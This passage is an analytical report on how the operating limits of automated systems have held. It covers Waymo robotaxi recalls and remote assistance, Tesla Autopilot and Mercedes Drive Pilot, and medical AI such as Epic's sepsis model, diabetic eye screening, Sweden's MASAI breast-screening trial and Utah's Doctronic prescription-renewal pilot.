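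### Help from remote staff

In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to requests from a car or suggest what it should do, but they usually do not steer it. This is a form of human check, but staff can help only if the car sends a request or someone notices a problem in time.

Neither condition is easy to meet on a freeway. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help. At 65 mph it travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be well inside the zone before remote staff had looked at the pictures and replied. Waymo's June remedy gave remote staff a larger role after a car had entered a zone, when it might be moving slowly or have stopped. The passenger may have the best view. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in the Bay Area, who noticed it behaving strangely as the lanes merged.

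Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars being unable to drive without working signals. Waymo gave a different explanation soon afterwards, saying that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that the power cut produced so many requests that the answers came late.

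Suppose 800 cars each ask one question an hour, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them would keep about seven people busy. If the traffic lights fail and each car asks 20 questions an hour, about 133 people would be needed. By Waymo's account, the boundary and detection both held during the power cut, and the cars abstained as designed. There were too few people to handle the number of cases that a single cause produced. An owner should therefore have enough people for a failure that affects many cases at once, or give the system something safe to do while it waits. Stopping is safe in a car park, but a car that stops at a junction can block an ambulance.

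California's new rules also set standards for remote operations staff, according to Sierra Daily News. Training would help these staff handle hard questions, but it would not make up for having too few of them.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, the overall safety record is strong. According to Waymo's latest figures, reported by Potter, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. Early in 2026, Parameter reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. The figures are Waymo's own and depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison, but an error in that choice would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

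Driverless cars still hit people. Claims Journal reports that two federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

The average also says little about freeways. Waymo offered freeway trips in only five metropolitan areas, and for only part of the year. Suppose 5% of its miles were on freeways and its cars were no safer there than human drivers, but had 97% fewer serious crashes everywhere else. If human drivers crashed equally often per mile on both kinds of road, the overall reduction would be

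1 − (0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 100%) = 92%

A company could therefore report more than 90% fewer crashes while having no advantage on freeways. These shares are invented, and Waymo's freeway record may be much better. A regulator would need separate freeway figures to find out.

Crash rates also leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes, so a comparison of crashes excludes those incidents. But a car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people. Even 127 million miles without such a disaster would rule out only rates above about one per 42 million miles, and few of those miles would have been near road works.

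California's order fits both kinds of evidence. It took the cars off freeways, where the same error kept happening, but let them continue on other streets. As a result, some passengers will take longer trips, and others will switch to human drivers, who may be more likely to crash.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Waymo's software and staff are responsible for keeping its cars inside their permitted domain. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, left much of that job to the driver. According to the owner's manual, its steering feature was for use on controlled-access highways by a fully attentive driver, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

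NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do, and that drivers expected more of it than it could deliver.

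These counts show how a written limit can fail when the driver who must enforce it has stopped paying attention. The driver had to watch for rare events and then take over suddenly, a combination Bainbridge had warned about in automated plants. The counts do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because they come without a comparable rate for people driving unaided.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and checks on drivers' attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether that remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. The later query about Waymo and school buses also concerns whether a fix has worked, but Waymo can at least install a fix on every car without relying on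 passengers to accept it.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes took a much narrower approach with Drive Pilot. Inside its permitted domain, the driver could stop watching the road and read or watch a film, but had to be ready to take over within about ten seconds of a request. If the driver did not respond, the car would stop.

California allowed Mercedes's system in 2023, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, flooded roads and heavy rain or fog. Waymo later issued recalls over two of these conditions, flooding and construction zones. Mercedes could exclude them because a driver was always present to take over. A driverless taxi that reaches a flooded road has no driver to take over, so it must at least be able to stop.

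The narrow domain made the system less useful. In the United States, Mercedes charged about $2,500 a year for it. A commuter who drives 300 hours a year, a tenth of them in slow highway traffic in daylight and good weather, would pay about $83 for each hour of use. According to a California State Assembly paper, only one company has a permit to deploy this kind of system, while 36 have permits to test automated vehicles with a driver.

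In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that it would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, the model in which the system had first gone on sale. The German newspaper Handelsblatt attributed the decision to weak demand and high costs. Mercedes turned instead to a driver-assistance system that works on many more roads, including in cities, but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Because so few people had used Drive Pilot, its record shows little about how safe it was.

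## How limits on medical AI have held

Hospitals confine some AI systems much more tightly than others. A system that warns of sepsis may score every adult patient in the hospital every 15 minutes, while one that screens for diabetic eye disease may accept only certain patients and photographs from one model of camera. A Swedish trial of breast screening kept a radiologist involved in every decision. In Utah, a new AI service renews prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list.

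### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An early warning could therefore save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

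Between 2021 and 2024, several groups outside the company tested this first version, and many found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. This shortcut may explain part of the problem, because doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could learn to flag patients whose doctors already suspected one.

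Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the first version ran silently. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results when each health system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model can score.

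| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases the model could not score in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Yet Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install such models without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

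The last column shows the drawback of a sensible limit. Scores vary a lot in the first hour of a visit, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour and before a blood count. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases. A supplier that quotes a system's accuracy inside its permitted domain should therefore also report how many cases fall outside that domain.

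False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. Its results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. The recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

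### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported getting too many. The nurses' reports came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. No written limit on age, ward or symptoms could have excluded Covid-19 patients in advance, because Epic released the model before the disease existed.

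*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations for the nurses' complaints. The new patients may have made the model less accurate (a distribution shift), or the alerts may have been accurate but too many for the staff to handle when over a quarter of hospitalised patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Retraining might fix the first problem but would do little about the second, which would need more staff or fewer alerts.

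The nurses could see there were too many alerts long before anyone could compare the scores with outcomes. They could not tell from the number of alerts alone which explanation was right, but the hospital could pause the alerts without knowing. During the pause, patients with ordinary sepsis lost the warning as well.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described earlier, is now called LumineticsCore. Its limits are much narrower, covering one camera model and only adults with diabetes who have no diagnosis of retinopathy. It gives a result during an ordinary clinic visit, without a specialist. Many of its patients might otherwise get no eye examination. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* notes that only half of people with poorly controlled diabetes get the yearly screening they need.

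In the 900-patient trial that supported its authorisation, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system with those rates would refer 87 of them to a specialist, miss 13, and refer 84 people who do not have it. An unnecessary referral takes up a specialist's time and a patient's day, and a patient whose disease is missed may wait a year for the next screening.

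A later Dutch study, *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, found broadly similar accuracy. The system detected between 79% and 91% of cases and correctly cleared between 85% and 94% of healthy patients, depending on the grading standard used to define the disease. A clinic that measures a lower detection rate than the trial's should therefore check which definition its graders use before concluding that the system has become worse.

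In routine use, some photographs are also missing or blurred. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* says many accuracy studies overlook this problem by using high-quality images. A system that rejects a poor image is abstaining, and the benefit depends on what the clinic does next. Suppose the clinic cannot get usable photographs of 150 of the 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 150 have the disease. The system would detect about 70 of the other 80 cases. With the same accuracy on usable photographs, the clinic would miss about ten cases if it sent all 150 patients to a specialist who found every case, and about 30 if it sent none of them.

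The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to keep clinics within the limits. The accuracy figures do not show how often clinics test patients outside these limits, such as someone who already has a diagnosis. A clinic could find out by comparing a sample of its tests with the patients' records.

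### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could also use the software's output in their decisions.

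The software could therefore remove one of the two human readings but could not clear a woman by itself. If it gave a low score to a mammogram that showed cancer, a radiologist still had a chance to find the cancer.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers took it only as evidence that detection had not fallen, because the apparent increase could have been due to chance. A later analysis found a clearer increase.

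| Result | Double reading | Reading with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, early analysis | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women called back for more tests, early analysis | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| False positives, early analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. For 1,000 women, that means about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so roughly 120 mammograms would have had a second reading.

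Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit probably genuine, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the extra cancers would otherwise have become dangerous, finding them early should also reduce the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a normal result. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was unacceptably worse than double reading, and ruling that out is easier than showing that AI support was better.

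MASAI's arrangement still exposes radiologists to automation bias, and most mammograms had no second reader to correct the resulting errors. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists, hid the AI's results from them and used the software as an independent third reader. This also did better than conventional reading, but keeping both human readings loses most of the reduction in workload.

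### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. A patient chooses a medicine, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, so Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules for a trial period of 12 months, which the parties could extend. The limits appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

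- **Drugs:** The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a list, which excludes controlled substances.
- **Decisions:** It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new one or change a dose.
- **Checks:** It must confirm the patient's identity, examine a photograph of the bottle or label, and look for a more recent prescription in a national database.
- **Escalation:** It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.
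- **Review:** Doctors check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy and those of the next 1,000 afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls these safeguards meaningful, but the first stage averages only 1.3 patients per drug (250 patients across 192 drugs), so it may not test some drugs at all. Even if none of the 250 patients had a serious error, the rule of three would show only that the serious error rate was below about 1.2%. Nonalgorithmic describes the first stage as 250 requests for each group of medicines, which would be a better test, but the agreement counts 250 patients overall.

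#### Early results

Utah published results for the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing every request. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases passed to them. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back and pass on about 87 cases unnecessarily.

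Doctronic has publicised a higher agreement rate of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases. Counting approval by either doctor can only raise the rate. The second doctor shared the first one's doubts in about a third of the disputed cases, while doctors had doubts about only 9% of renewals overall, so the disputed cases probably did contain something unusual.

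Another, more basic weakness of both figures is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to learn that a patient had developed kidney disease, the reviewer would not know either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer.

Later figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which journalists obtained. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of completed renewals. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

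#### What the AI cannot see

The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not whether those drugs are still safe. A patient may have become pregnant or developed kidney disease since the last prescription without any change in the database. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office considered requiring access to patients' health records, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free video appointment. A strict rule could exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Pharmacists and online clinics already renew some prescriptions with little information, but the office acknowledged that this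 comparison is incomplete, because missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

The memo relied partly on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and Nonalgorithmic reports that both need blood tests for safe use. The memo itself proposed a blood test for patients taking another listed drug, chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions and doctor's visits for three drugs that prevent blood clots. These proposals followed criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, about four months after the launch.

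#### The dispute over doctors' review

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They said that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision and that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

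That review protects patients during the first stage, but this does not justify removing it later. The American College of Physicians objects specifically to renewals that no doctor examines at the time. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five people on the board overseeing the programme was a doctor.

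The critics also ask who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The eye-screening company, by contrast, accepted liability.

Supporters can fairly reply that going without medicine is also dangerous. The memo cites an estimate that associates patients' failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Faster renewals might prevent some of these deaths, but after about three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had planned to measure most benefits in later stages.

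*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October Utah approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. Doctronic's limits did not change, but the state had moved from renewals to new prescriptions in nine months, before the independent review of the first pilot was complete.

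### Changing a system after approval

Test results apply to the version tested. Health-law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, is concerned that once a system is in use, its supplier may change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more medicines, because doctors had found many escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system.

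US law lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each could create. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

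Such a plan would need to test whether performance changes between software versions. For mammography software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which the MASAI trial used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway.

| Cancers given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
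| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of the cancers in the first row to a second radiologist, but radiologists had already found those cancers without it. The update made no real difference to the interval cancers, which screening had missed. Testing new versions only on cancers found at screening would therefore overstate the improvement. A test plan should also limit how many healthy women get the highest score. Otherwise, an update could pass by sending far more mammograms to two radiologists.

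A plan of this kind could cover retraining on images from a new scanner. Letting the software clear women without a radiologist would need its own evidence, because it would be a different use in which errors have different consequences. Each hospital that tunes Epic's sepsis model creates a slightly different version, so a good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the version at another.

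### Which limits held

The cases differ in who was in a position to notice a problem, as well as in how tight the limits were.

| System | Main limit | What happened | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Few limits on which adult patients it scored | Accuracy varied widely, and Michigan paused alerts within about a month of its first Covid-19 patient | Nurses, then outside researchers |
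| Eye screening | Stated patients and camera | Later Dutch results were close to those of the original trial | Researchers who graded the same patients' eyes |
| MASAI | A radiologist reads every mammogram | AI support found more cancers without a significant rise in false positives | Researchers who compared randomly assigned groups |
| Doctronic | Listed drugs, with doctors' review in stages | The state proposed tightening the drug list after about four months | Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards |

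Important warnings came from nurses in Michigan who dealt with the alerts every day and from board members in Utah who knew the risks of the listed drugs. Neither group had built the system it warned about. Doctronic's agreement rate could not have revealed the problem with the list, because its reviewers were judging individual renewals.

Only MASAI compared similar groups of patients with and without the AI. The other results mainly measure accuracy or agreement with doctors, so they don't show whether patients were better off.

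The narrower systems also had easier tasks in some respects. Retinal photographs vary less between clinics than the mix of illnesses does between hospitals, and sepsis is harder to define than most cancers. The eye-screening system might have held up better than the sepsis model even with looser limits. To tell whether the limits or the easier tasks explain the difference, researchers would have to test the same system inside and outside its permitted domain, for example by having specialists recheck photographs from cameras that the FDA did not authorise.
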